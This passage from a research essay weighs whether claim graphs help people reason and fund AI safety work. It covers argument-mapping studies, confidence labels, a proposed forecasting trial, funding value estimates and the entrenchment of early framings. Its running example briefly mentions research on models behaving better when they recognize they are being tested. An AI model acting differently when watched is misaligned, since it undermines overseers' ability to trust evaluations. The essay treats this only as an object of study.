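Earlier studies found similar gains but had weaker designs. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course using argument maps. The average effect was about 0.7, rising to 0.85 where mapping was the main activity. Van Gelder put the effect of an ordinary semester at college at 0.11 and that of critical-thinking courses in general at 0.34. A later meta-analysis, summarized by Clearing House Unterricht (2023), found an average of 0.30 for critical-thinking teaching at all ages. But these figures come from different students and tests, and van Gelder noted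 that nobody had run a large randomized trial of mapping.

The measured effect also depends on the test. Most of the earlier studies used a critical-thinking test whose two versions share some items. Cullen and colleagues report that when students took that test and also answered LSAT questions, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large.

A May 2026 meta-analysis of 14 studies also found that argument visualization tools improve students' critical thinking and writing, according to Fairleigh Dickinson University, where one of its authors teaches. Students gained most when the tools were combined with focused instruction rather than used throughout a course. This fits poorly with van Gelder's finding that more intensive mapping brings more improvement.

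All of these studies concern people who practice making maps. They suggest that the editors of a claim graph might learn to reason better, but someone who reads the graph for twenty minutes gets no such practice.

### Building a model of one question

Intelligence analysts, like the editors of a claim graph, weigh conflicting evidence and say how likely a conclusion is. The CREATE program at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded four academic teams to develop software for reasoning in groups. One team produced BARD, whose users build a Bayesian network, the kind of probability model described in the previous section. They share drafts anonymously, and a facilitator helps them agree on a report.

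Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to teams using BARD or to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, they wrote reports on three reasoning problems, and markers scored the reports against a list of correct points. The teams earned 41 percent of the available points and the individuals 17 percent. The effect sizes were 1.4 to 2.2, very large for a reasoning aid.

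Because the trial compared teams that had the software with individuals who didn't, it can't show how much of the benefit came from teamwork. The developers' earlier trial, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave BARD to individuals and compared them with people who had only generic training in probabilistic reasoning. Korb and colleagues report that the individuals with BARD earned 48 percent of the points and those without it earned 32 percent, an effect size of 0.8. The software therefore seems to help even without teamwork.

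BARD may help less with AI safety. Its developers wrote the test problems and supplied every probability the participants needed. The participants only had to combine the probabilities correctly, whereas an editor of AI safety claims has to estimate them first. Even with the probabilities supplied, participants had difficulty with dependent evidence. In the final week, which tested whether people would count overlapping evidence twice, the teams averaged 5.4 points out of 16 and the individuals 3.0.

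About half of the participants in each group dropped out. IARPA planned its own, more independent trial of all four CREATE systems, but so many volunteers left that the trial ended early without usable data.

Analysts also use a simpler method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then mark how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The method is supposed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* tested this layout and found that it may work less well than the reverse, with hypotheses down the side. It adds that intelligence organizations adopt such techniques because they look sensible and rarely test them. The designers of a claim graph could easily make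 the same mistake of adopting a sensible-looking format without testing it.

Teaching people how to arrange information may be more reliable than giving them a template. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* addresses errors such as estimating probabilities for an event and its opposite that don't add up to 1.

### Reading somebody else's map

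Most users of a claim graph would read a map that others had made. The closest test of this is a trial in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which gave 204 people 15 puzzles, each with reasoning written by an AI model. Some participants saw the reasoning as an argument map, and others saw the same statements as text with headings and bullet points. Participants answered each puzzle, read the reasoning, and then could change their answer. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

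On verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, people with maps followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people with text and replaced it with the right answer 13 points more often. Both benefits came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. But on visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes, people with maps rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often and corrected wrong reasoning 23 points less often, perhaps because an abstract map is hard to check against a picture.

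The first result is encouraging because arguments about AI safety are mostly verbal. But a puzzle has one right answer, which a reader can check from the information given. Wang and colleagues caution that real problems often involve ambiguity and value judgments that don't divide into steps.

The benefit on verbal puzzles also went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, notes that a visual aid's value may depend on the reader, and that some people ignore such aids because they find them confusing or untrustworthy.

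Maps helped people solve verbal puzzles, but those who used them were less satisfied and found the task more demanding. On visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with the maps even though they did worse. Counting how many readers return to a claim graph, as suggested earlier for a small trial, would therefore measure demand but could be misleading about whether the graph helps.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested material closer to a claim graph. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. One version of the software matched each claim to evidence in the papers and marked claims that had no support, while the other gave ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI less after using the first version but relied on its text just as much. Checking claims was tiring, and their time was limited. A grantmaker might similarly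 notice a tension marked on a graph and fund the project anyway.

Showing readers the arguments on both sides may make them less deferential. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw an AI model's guess at the answer to a question, and some also saw AI-written arguments for each of the two possible answers. Those who saw the arguments moved less toward the guess. Someone who started at 50 percent would move, on average, to about 74 percent with the arguments and 83 percent without them. People who saw the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

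Newer tools have not yet been tested this way. *Glassbox* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into an argument map in one of four styles. Its developers found no systematic loss in the model's accuracy from making the map. They plan to study whether the maps help people find planted errors.

### How readers interpret verbal labels

A label can't improve readers' calibration if they misunderstand it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what numbers they associated with the IPCC's likelihood terms. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people gave lower numbers than the IPCC's definitions for high-probability terms and higher numbers for low-probability ones, and the ranges for different terms overlapped. Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions helped only slightly.

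Readers seem to interpret likelihood terms better when the numbers are printed beside them. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites two earlier studies in which including the range in the text improved interpretation, and several of its own participants asked for this. A claim graph should therefore show "very likely (90–100%)" every time rather than make readers look up the range in a key.

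Without numbers, readers can't tell that they interpret a word differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person uses terms like "likely" fairly consistently, though context can change this, and that usage varies widely between people. One person may take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75. Institutions differ too. US intelligence analysts use "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent, so they could apply it to a claim with an 85 percent chance of being true. The IPCC would call that claim only "likely."

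People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is severe. This is a particular problem for AI safety. A reader who sees "unlikely" on a page about benchmark scores and again on a page about human extinction may think the second "unlikely" means a higher probability, even if the editors of both pages meant 10 percent.

Many organizations still prefer words. *Verbal probabilities* explains that they want to avoid false precision, which was also one of the objections in Longterm Wiki's strategy memo. Putting a range beside the word partly addresses that concern by showing readers how imprecise the estimate is.

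A second label for the quality of the evidence would also affect readers. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants made decisions using forecasts that showed both numerical uncertainty and the forecaster's confidence (low, medium or high). The confidence label changed their decisions even though they had the numbers, especially when the decision was close. But the effect of "medium" didn't consistently fall between those of "low" and "high," so editors can't assume readers treat the grades as evenly spaced.

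### Whether labels change beliefs and trust

Experiments with AI assistants suggest that editors would lose little of their readers' trust by publishing low confidence labels, but also that readers make little use of the labels. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. They varied whether the answer was correct and, separately, whether a confidence indicator was high or low. Some indicators used words and others percentages (85 or 30 percent).

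Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. An arbitrary label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much effect. Readers who took the labels of 85 and 30 percent seriously should have rated the two groups of answers much further apart.

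Participants trusted percentages slightly less than simple word labels. This may be partly because people don't know what the number measures. In interviews, some thought it was the chance that the answer was correct, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. However, Warren and colleagues measured reactions to a single answer, and people who use a claim graph for months might learn how reliable its labels are.

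Other research suggests that labels can affect trust without improving decisions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites studies in which hedged wording lowered trust, and confident wording raised it even for wrong answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which showing a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust to its performance, but wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made with the model.

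Labels might also distract readers from the argument. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments that sometimes contained a fallacy, and some comments were labeled as written by a human or an AI. A fallacy lowered readers' confidence by a statistically significant amount only when the comment had no label. But the drop was tiny, from 3.90 to 3.79, and the difference between the labeled and unlabeled groups could easily be due to chance. These labels also described the source of a comment, not confidence in it.

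### A trial on AI safety questions

Nobody appears to have measured people's calibration on AI safety questions with and without a claim graph. A funder could do so in little more than a year. Participants, including newcomers and grantmaking staff, would first forecast the answers to 40 questions. The organizers would then randomly assign each person to spend two hours with a claim graph, a prose review or the original papers. Afterward, everyone would forecast again.

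The graph and the review should cover the same studies and state the same conclusions with the same confidence. Wang and colleagues matched their maps and text in this way, so only the format differed. A fourth group could use the graph with its labels hidden, which would separate the effect of the links from the effect of the labels.

The questions must resolve within a year, and participants shouldn't be able to answer them by copying a label. For the running example about test awareness, one question could be whether an independent team that repeats Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment on a newer open model will find a difference in compliance of at least 10 percentage points. The 50 replications proposed earlier would supply outcomes for many such questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how AI systems can write and resolve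 other questions.

The organizers should also plant a few errors in every format, such as a confidence label far too high or a study that doesn't support the claim attached to it. Participants would know that errors were possible but not where. Without these errors, a group could do well by trusting everything it read, and the trial would test the editors' accuracy more than the readers' judgment.

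The trial would need to be large, because any effect on forecasting scores is likely to be small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites Brier scores on a set of real-world questions of 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, a gap of 0.025. Two hours of reading probably won't turn an ordinary forecaster into a superforecaster, so the trial should be able to detect a difference of about 0.01. If people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure), an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires this many people per group:

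2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 251

Four groups would need about 1,000 people in total. The forecasts made before reading can reduce this number, because they show who was already good at forecasting. If scores before and after reading have a correlation of 0.7, about 128 people per group would be enough, or about 510 in total.

The organizers should choose questions on several subjects, because forecasts that depend on the same trend in AI can all be wrong together. They should report results by subject, and measure discrimination as well as calibration. In the automated-question study, one AI forecaster had a Brier score of 0.134, of which poor calibration accounted for only 0.013. If human readers are similar, a graph would help them more by showing which claims are more likely to hold up than by correcting overconfidence.

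Other precautions follow from the BARD trial. Participants should make both sets of forecasts in a single paid session, so that nobody has to return each week. The organizers should supervise the session or give everyone the same AI assistant. Some of the best performers in BARD's control group seem to have broken the rules by using other Bayesian methods or tools, and participants today could ask a chatbot for its forecasts.

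The comparison between the graph and the review matters most because it would help editors decide which to maintain. If both improved readers' judgment by the same amount over the original papers, editors could choose whichever took less work to keep current. If readers did equally well with the labels hidden, editors could stop assigning confidence numbers and spend the time checking links.

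## Do claim graphs change what gets researched and funded?

A claim graph could improve its readers' judgment without changing any grants. But its supporters expect that funders who can see which uncertain claims their choices depend on will pay for research on those claims, then move money according to the results. The benefit of this research is the value of information, which is how much better a funder can expect a decision to be if they answer a question first. The Forecasting Research Institute's measure, described earlier, covers only how much an answer would change someone's beliefs. A funder also needs to know whether the new belief would lead to a different choice.

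### What settling a claim is worth

Suppose a funder can afford one of two research programs. Program X produces 10 units of benefit if a certain claim is true and 2 if it is false. Program Y produces 5 either way. X could be research on model internals, and the claim could be D from the running example, that internals will reveal what behavioral tests miss. The author in that example gave D a probability of 30 percent, which makes the expected benefit of X:

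0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

The funder therefore chooses Y. But if a study could settle D beforehand, the funder would choose X whenever D turned out to be true and Y whenever it didn't:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5

The study raises the expected benefit from 5 to 6.5, so it is worth up to 1.5 units. If the label on D were 5 percent, the expected benefit would rise only to 5.25, and the study would be worth up to 0.25 units.

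Now suppose the study costs 0.5 units and the claim is labeled 5 percent when the evidence supports 30 percent. A funder who trusts the label won't pay for the study, and the field loses an expected net gain of 1 unit. The label also stays at 5 percent because nobody runs the study that would correct it.

Real studies rarely settle a claim, which makes a low label more damaging. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical study that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the claim is true.

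| Label on the claim | Value of settling it | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 37.5% | 1.88 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0 |

X is the better choice only if the claim is more than 37.5 percent likely. If the claim starts at 5 percent, a positive result from the imperfect study would raise it to 17 percent, so the funder would choose Y whatever the study found, and the study has no value for this decision. If the claim starts at 30 percent, a positive result would raise it to 63 percent and the funder would switch to X. Labeling errors therefore matter most when they put a claim on the wrong side of a funder's threshold, or so far from it that no affordable study seems worth running.

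These figures also assume that the funder will act on the study's findings. If the chance of that is only one in five, settling a claim labeled 30 percent is worth 0.3 units instead of 1.5.

### What medical researchers do with earlier evidence

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether people use a synthesis once it exists, because its trials and reviews are numerous enough to count. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research in reports* (2011) covers 1,523 trials that later appeared in 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of similar trials. The median trial report cited 21 percent of the earlier trials it could have cited. Of the reports that could have cited at least five earlier trials, nearly half cited one or none. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials existed. Researchers may have read trials that they didn't cite, but their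 reading probably didn't grow with the literature, since their reference lists didn't.

Citation has improved since then. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,003 trials, all published at least two years after a relevant Cochrane review. The share that cited any systematic review rose from 35.5 percent in 2007–08 to 71.8 percent in 2020–21. Some journals explicitly require authors to cite one, but Jia and colleagues found no link between such requirements and citation after adjusting for other differences. They suggest that journals may not enforce the requirements.

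A citation doesn't show that a review influenced the trial that cites it. *Randomised trial reports continue to be islands of evidence* (Clarke and Hopewell, 2013) examined the 35 trial reports in one month's issues of five leading medical journals. Five reports described the first trial of their kind, and only one described using an updated systematic review in designing the trial. Researchers sometimes cite a review but disregard its conclusion. Habre and colleagues found that 73 percent of the trials of one anesthetic treatment cited a review showing that the uncertainty about the treatment's effects had already been resolved.

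Funders could enforce the use of reviews more easily than journals could, because they can withhold money before a trial begins. *The use of systematic reviews in the planning, design and conduct* covers 48 successful applications for trial funding from Britain's National Institute for Health Research. The applicants referred to a systematic review in 37 of these and used one to plan the trial in 20. In seven of the other 11, they stated that no earlier trials existed, though it was unclear how thoroughly they had searched. Neither the referees' comments nor the funding board's minutes mentioned the missing reviews.

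The wider literature has similar findings. *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* covers 69 studies of how health researchers work. Of these, 23 found redundant clinical research and 15 found that researchers made little or no use of reviews to justify new work. But when a review persuades someone not to run a trial, there is no trial report to count. All these studies can therefore show that many researchers ignored the available evidence, but not how many wasteful trials the reviews prevented.

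Doctors accept systematic reviews as a standard tool, but the habit of citing them still took more than a decade to spread. A new claim graph in AI safety would have no such standing, so its builders shouldn't expect researchers to consult it just because it exists.

### Maps of missing evidence

Funders of international development use evidence gap maps, which are closer in purpose to a claim graph. A map is usually a grid with interventions down the side and outcomes across the top. Each cell shows the studies of how that intervention affects that outcome, so an empty cell marks a question nobody has studied. *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (2021), a working paper from a research consortium that the UK government supports, presents the maps as one part of a larger system for supplying evidence.

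It is much less clear what these maps have changed. The William T. Grant Foundation reports that, despite sustained investment in getting policymakers to use research, evidence on what works "has remained fragmented." The Pan-African Collective for Evidence, which promotes evidence maps, is still assembling that evidence. It has responded with a living map of the studies, and its researchers also worked on the systematic review *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025).

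Gap maps show which studies are missing but not whether anyone needs them. As the example of programs X and Y illustrates, filling a gap has no value to a decision-maker if no plausible result would change the decision. A claim graph could do better by recording which decisions depend on each claim and how probable the claim would have to be for each decision to change.

People seem more willing to use a synthesis they asked for. A follow-up study of rapid reviews, which are faster and less thorough than full systematic reviews, found that the commissioning agencies had used almost all of them. This is partly a selection effect, because an agency that pays for a review usually has a decision to make. For the same reason, a small claim graph that a grantmaker requests before choosing between two programs is more likely to affect the choice than a large one that its builders hope grantmakers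 will find.

### Longterm Wiki's estimates of its own value

Longterm Wiki's design includes a mapping from worldviews to funding priorities, and two estimates of what such influence would be worth differ widely. A strategy document put the wiki's value at $15 million to $40 million a year. *LongtermWiki Impact Model*, dated February 2026, reduced this to between $100,000 and $500,000, against a cost of about $400,000 a year for two full-time staff. The gap shows how much such an estimate depends on a few assumptions, and neither figure is evidence about how funders behave.

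The most important is whether information changes what funders do. The strategy document assumed that funders with better information would make better decisions. The later model starts with $300 million a year in AI safety funding and assumes that 10 to 20 percent of it comes from funders who might use the wiki. It then assumes that 3 percent of their spending decisions change and that each change is a 20 percent improvement. Taking 15 percent as the middle of the range gives:

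$300 million × 0.15 × 0.03 × 0.20 = $270,000

If all of those decisions changed instead of 3 percent, the estimated benefit from funders would be $9 million, or 33 times as large. Longterm Wiki also criticizes its earlier estimate for ignoring what readers would have learned elsewhere, counting every influenced decision as an improved one, and relying on long chains of optimistic probabilities.

One such chain ends with somebody at an organization like Anthropic seeing the wiki and building something similar. The model's total excludes this as too uncertain, which is reasonable. Multiplying the chain's four probability ranges gives a chance of 0.05 to 1.3 percent, although another part of the same page gives 0.5 to 5 percent. With a payoff of $5 million to $50 million, the lower range gives an expected value of $2,500 to $630,000. The upper figure is slightly more than the model's total.

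| Benefit | Central estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Faster training for new researchers | $300,000 |
| Better-informed funders | $200,000 |
| Coordination and shared vocabulary | $100,000 |
| Influence on policy | $25,000 |
| Total | $625,000 |

The total is above the top of the model's headline range. Longterm Wiki explains that it lowered the figure to allow for uncertainty and optimism bias, but not how it chose the size of the reduction. That choice determines whether the project looks worthwhile. At $625,000 the wiki would return $1.56 for each dollar spent, and at $100,000 it would return 25 cents. Nearly half of the total comes from saving new researchers' time, a benefit that would exist even if no grants changed.

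#### Where the base rates come from

The model takes its 3 percent figure from "GiveWell surveys" without linking to one. GiveWell is a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors. This figure appears to come instead from Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010), a survey of 4,000 Americans with household incomes above $80,000. Of these donors, 85 percent said they cared about charities' performance, 32 percent cared and did some research before giving, 21 percent researched performance in particular, and 3 percent gave based on how charities compared.

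The survey asked private donors to describe their habits. Hope Consulting didn't give them new information and observe whether their giving changed, so the survey doesn't measure how often information changes a decision. The wiki's model treats foundations like these donors, but the survey is an even poorer guide to professional grantmakers, whose job is to compare projects. One donor in a focus group drew a similar distinction: "I'm not a mini-foundation; don't treat me like one."

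The model also applies the figure at the wrong stage. The 3 percent is a share of all donors, most of whom do no research, but the model has already narrowed its audience to funders who might use the wiki. Among the surveyed donors who researched performance, 3 in 21, or 14 percent, gave on that basis. Using 14 percent would raise the $270,000 to about $1.3 million. This large change shows how little support the original number has, though the higher figure is no better as an estimate of the wiki's value because it relies on the same unsuitable donors.

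Another of the model's base rates comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The model divides about 107 significant career plan changes a year by about 100,000 users to get 0.1 percent. Longterm Wiki cites this rate as a reason to doubt that researchers would use its training material, yet its largest estimated benefit assumes that the wiki reaches 20 to 40 percent of new researchers and saves each 1.5 months. Changing careers is a much bigger step than reading an introduction, so the low rate may not apply to training at all. The model's figures on think tanks' influence, which it credits to several authors without links, need the same checking before anyone reuses them.

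Longterm Wiki puts the probability that information changes funders' behavior at 20 percent. By its own reasoning, this claim is worth investigating early. Interviewing a few grantmakers would cost little compared with $400,000 a year, and could show whether the wiki should be written for funders or for newcomers.

### How AI safety sets priorities now

A claim graph would have to improve on how funders already choose. Grantmakers rely heavily on their own judgment, and some of their choices are public. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas, on which it wanted to spend $40 million. Applicants could see from the list what the funder wanted, but a reader who disagreed with it would still have needed to know which beliefs led Open Philanthropy to include one area and leave out another.

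Published research agendas cover more of the field but seldom say what should come first. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, point to several good overviews of technical research, including the International AI Safety Report, and note that none of them explicitly ranks research directions. They tried to supply a ranking by asking researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security on two five-point scales:

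- Importance was agreement that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability was agreement that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the average ratings gave each area a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The highest scores mostly went to practical work on evaluating and monitoring AI systems, while theoretical research on how deep learning works scored near the bottom. Several kinds of security work, such as controlling access to models, rated high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger and longer investments.

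The detailed ranking rests on very few people. The team invited 515 researchers and 53 responded, most of whom rated only a few areas. It left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. The top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and four for tractability. If one more person had rated its importance as 3, its score would have been:

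4.5 × 4.25 = 19.1

That would have moved it from first place to a tie for fourth. The published list of the 15 most promising areas also includes two that averaged below 4 on at least one scale, although the stated requirement is an average of at least 4 on both.

Another problem is that different people rated different areas, and many may have been rating their own. The team recruited mainly researchers who had written important papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well, which makes sense for judging tractability. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether people favored their own areas, because the survey was anonymous. They describe the results as directional, which seems right. The survey is better evidence that experts favor evaluation over theory than that they favor any one kind of evaluation over another.

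A claim graph could add the reasons behind the ratings. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden capabilities, more than rated any other area, and gave it averages of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Some of them probably believed something like claim C, that behavioral tests understate how badly models act in use. If new evidence weakened C, a graph linking their ratings to C could alert the people who had relied on it. With only the averages, the team would have to survey everyone again. O'Brien and colleagues propose follow-up workshops to explore respondents' reasoning. They also propose a continuously updated survey, because new kinds of models had already raised new problems by publication.

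### Looking for a grant that a map changed

There seems to be no public record of a claim map changing an AI safety grant or research agenda. Some maps, such as MTAIR, have received grants, but this shows only that funders thought a map might be useful. The 2025 survey can't have prompted Open Philanthropy's $40 million call, which closed the month before the survey appeared. Longterm Wiki says its estimate would rise if funders reported using the wiki in real decisions, but it cites no such reports.

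This absence is only weak evidence that maps have no effect. Grantmakers rarely publish their reasons, and a map might change a decision through a conversation that nobody records. Later interviews wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people may credit a map with a decision they would have made anyway.

A funder could test this more reliably by adding a budget exercise to the trial proposed in the last section. Before reading, each grantmaker would write down how they would divide a budget among several proposals, which claims the division depended on, and how probable each claim would have to be for them to change the division. After reading, they would divide the budget again. The funder could then see how much the division changed and whether it changed for the reasons the grantmakers had given in advance. Later results could show whether the changes were improvements, although that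 might take years.

The funder could also ask applicants to name the claim their study would test and the decision that would depend on the answer. Reviewers would have to reject or return applications that left this out. Otherwise the question might make no measurable difference, as happened with the medical journals' citation rules.

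## Do claim graphs entrench early framings?

Critics of claim graphs worry that early framings will persist, whatever their merit, because later work is organized around them. A funder who asks applicants which claim their study would test will mostly receive proposals about claims already in the graph. Whoever starts a graph decides which claims it contains, how to word them and which ones count as opposed. Editors then file new evidence under those claims, and may not record evidence that fits none of them. For example, a hurried editor could have filed Zhuang and Aranguri's experiment as mixed evidence on claim B, that models behave better when they recognize a test, and lowered its confidence label from 0.9 to 0.6. The label would have been more accurate, but the graph would have omitted the experiment's distinction between kinds of test.

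It is hard to show that claim graphs entrench early framings, because good framings also last. The most convincing evidence would come from cases where chance determined the starting point or where the early view had little support. Research on online ratings, Wikipedia, medical citations and models of scientific communities covers four ways entrenchment could happen.

### Anchoring on the first number

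The strongest evidence concerns early ratings. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a Reddit-like news site where users vote items up or down. They randomly gave some comments a positive first vote, some a negative one and others none. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32 percent more likely to rate a comment favorably if it had received a fake positive vote, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. Because the votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality can't explain these effects.

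Fake negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that changed opinions explain at least part of the result, and reports little sign that the early votes simply attracted a different kind of voter.

Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They added random votes to posts and comments within an hour of finding them and recorded the scores four days later. A positive vote raised the final scores of posts by 11 percent but had no reliable effect on comments. A negative vote lowered the scores of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent. Reddit shows high-scoring items first, so a vote could affect how many people saw an item as well as what they thought of it. Both experiments found that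 one early vote can affect the final score, but they differed on which kind of vote has the larger effect.

Neither study tested confidence labels. A vote takes a second and records approval, whereas an editor who changes a label from 0.6 to 0.5 has presumably looked at some evidence. Muchnik and colleagues also found herding on politics and business but not on economics or information technology, so the effect may not extend to AI safety. The closest evidence on probabilities comes from the Center for Open Science, which suggested, but didn't test, that forecasters in its competition anchored on earlier replication rates.

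Still, careful reasoning doesn't fully protect people from early opinions. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes a game in which each player privately draws three marbles from a bag, then announces whether the bag seems to hold more red or more blue. Say the first three players announce red, and the fourth has drawn two blue marbles and one red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel out the fourth player's evidence. The other two announcements add further evidence for red, so the fourth player says red, and so do all the later players, even if most of them draw more blue marbles than red. Everyone has reasoned sensibly, but the group can be wrong because each player hears the others' conclusions without seeing their marbles.

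In laboratory versions of this game, groups waste information, and players give too much weight to late announcements that add almost nothing. An editor who sees three earlier labels of 0.8 on a claim is in the same position as the fourth player, unless the graph shows the evidence behind each label.

### The survival of the first text

The evidence that early wording persists is much weaker. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave built a tool that colors each passage of a Wikipedia page by author and shows how long it survives (*Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*). After examining the histories of more than 70 pages, they described a "first-mover advantage", in which a page's initial text lasted longer and changed less than later additions. They suggested that the first author sets the tone.

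However, they didn't measure this advantage, and their statistics on the whole encyclopedia cover vandalism and page length. The first text on a page is often a basic definition, which may last because nobody has reason to change it. The pages also didn't generally stabilize. Heavily edited ones kept growing, and 21 percent of edits shortened a page.

They also observed that Wikipedia's editors inserted and deleted text more often than they moved it, possibly because the editing window showed only 25 lines at a time, which made long pages awkward to rearrange. Editors of a claim graph would have a similar reason to leave its outline alone. Adding a claim under an existing question takes one new link, but replacing the question means checking every link attached to it. The claims could therefore keep changing while the questions above them stay the same.

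In *Cumulative Knowledge and Open Source Content Growth*, Aaltonen and Seiler (2014) analyzed eight years of Wikipedia edits and found that longer pages received significantly more editing, even after accounting for the subject's popularity. If claim graphs work the same way, claims with full pages would keep improving while missing claims got no attention. But the extra editing would also give people more chances to notice that a claim was badly worded.

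### Repetition that looks like confirmation

The clearest case of a poorly supported claim gaining authority comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. He collected the 242 papers that discussed the claim and traced 675 citations among them.

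Ten of the papers mattered most because they reported original data on whether the protein and related molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibers in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to the ten.

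Reviews then amplified the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains leading from one paper to another through the papers they cite. Of the 220,553 supportive paths, 63 percent ran through a single review that contained no new data. Path counts exaggerate the growth, because three papers citing a review that cites four others create 12 two-step paths without any new experiment. But the same multiplication can give a reader who follows the references the impression of overwhelming support.

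The wording became more certain as the claim was cited. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. In a later paper that cited it, this became a statement of fact that the deposits come before other damage. The equivalent in a claim graph would be a confidence label rising from 0.5 to 0.95 because people had repeated the claim, with no study to justify the increase.

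This is one claim, selected by one neurologist, who also classified the citations as supportive or critical. A second researcher checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with original data. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Researchers who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, while a paper questioning its effectiveness received two citations. Some citations are also simply wrong. *MyCites* reports an analysis of 306 citations in ecology, of which 7.2 percent gave no support to the statement they were attached to.

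### A shared map and less exploration

A map that everybody uses might also lead researchers to settle on the same answer too soon. This worry draws on a computer model of scientific communities in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007). The model can be pictured as a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that drug A works half the time, but they don't know whether drug B works slightly more often or slightly less often. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently favor to a batch of patients, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

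Only doctors who prescribe B learn anything new about it. If B is better but by chance produces a run of poor results, doctors who all see each other's results may all switch to A. They then stop collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake, like the funder in the last section who skipped a study because of a mistaken 5 percent label. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others, fewer doctors see the poor results, so somebody is more likely to keep prescribing B. The ring takes longer to agree but more often agrees on the better drug.

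But the advantage of limited communication depends on the details. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations over a wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 runs for each. The original model had set B's success rate at 50.1 percent, barely better than A's 50 percent. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when B worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 doctors and B at 50.1 percent, the results were:

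| Who shares results | Runs that settled on the better drug | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | 99.12% | 20 |
| Each doctor with two others | 100% | 1,977 |

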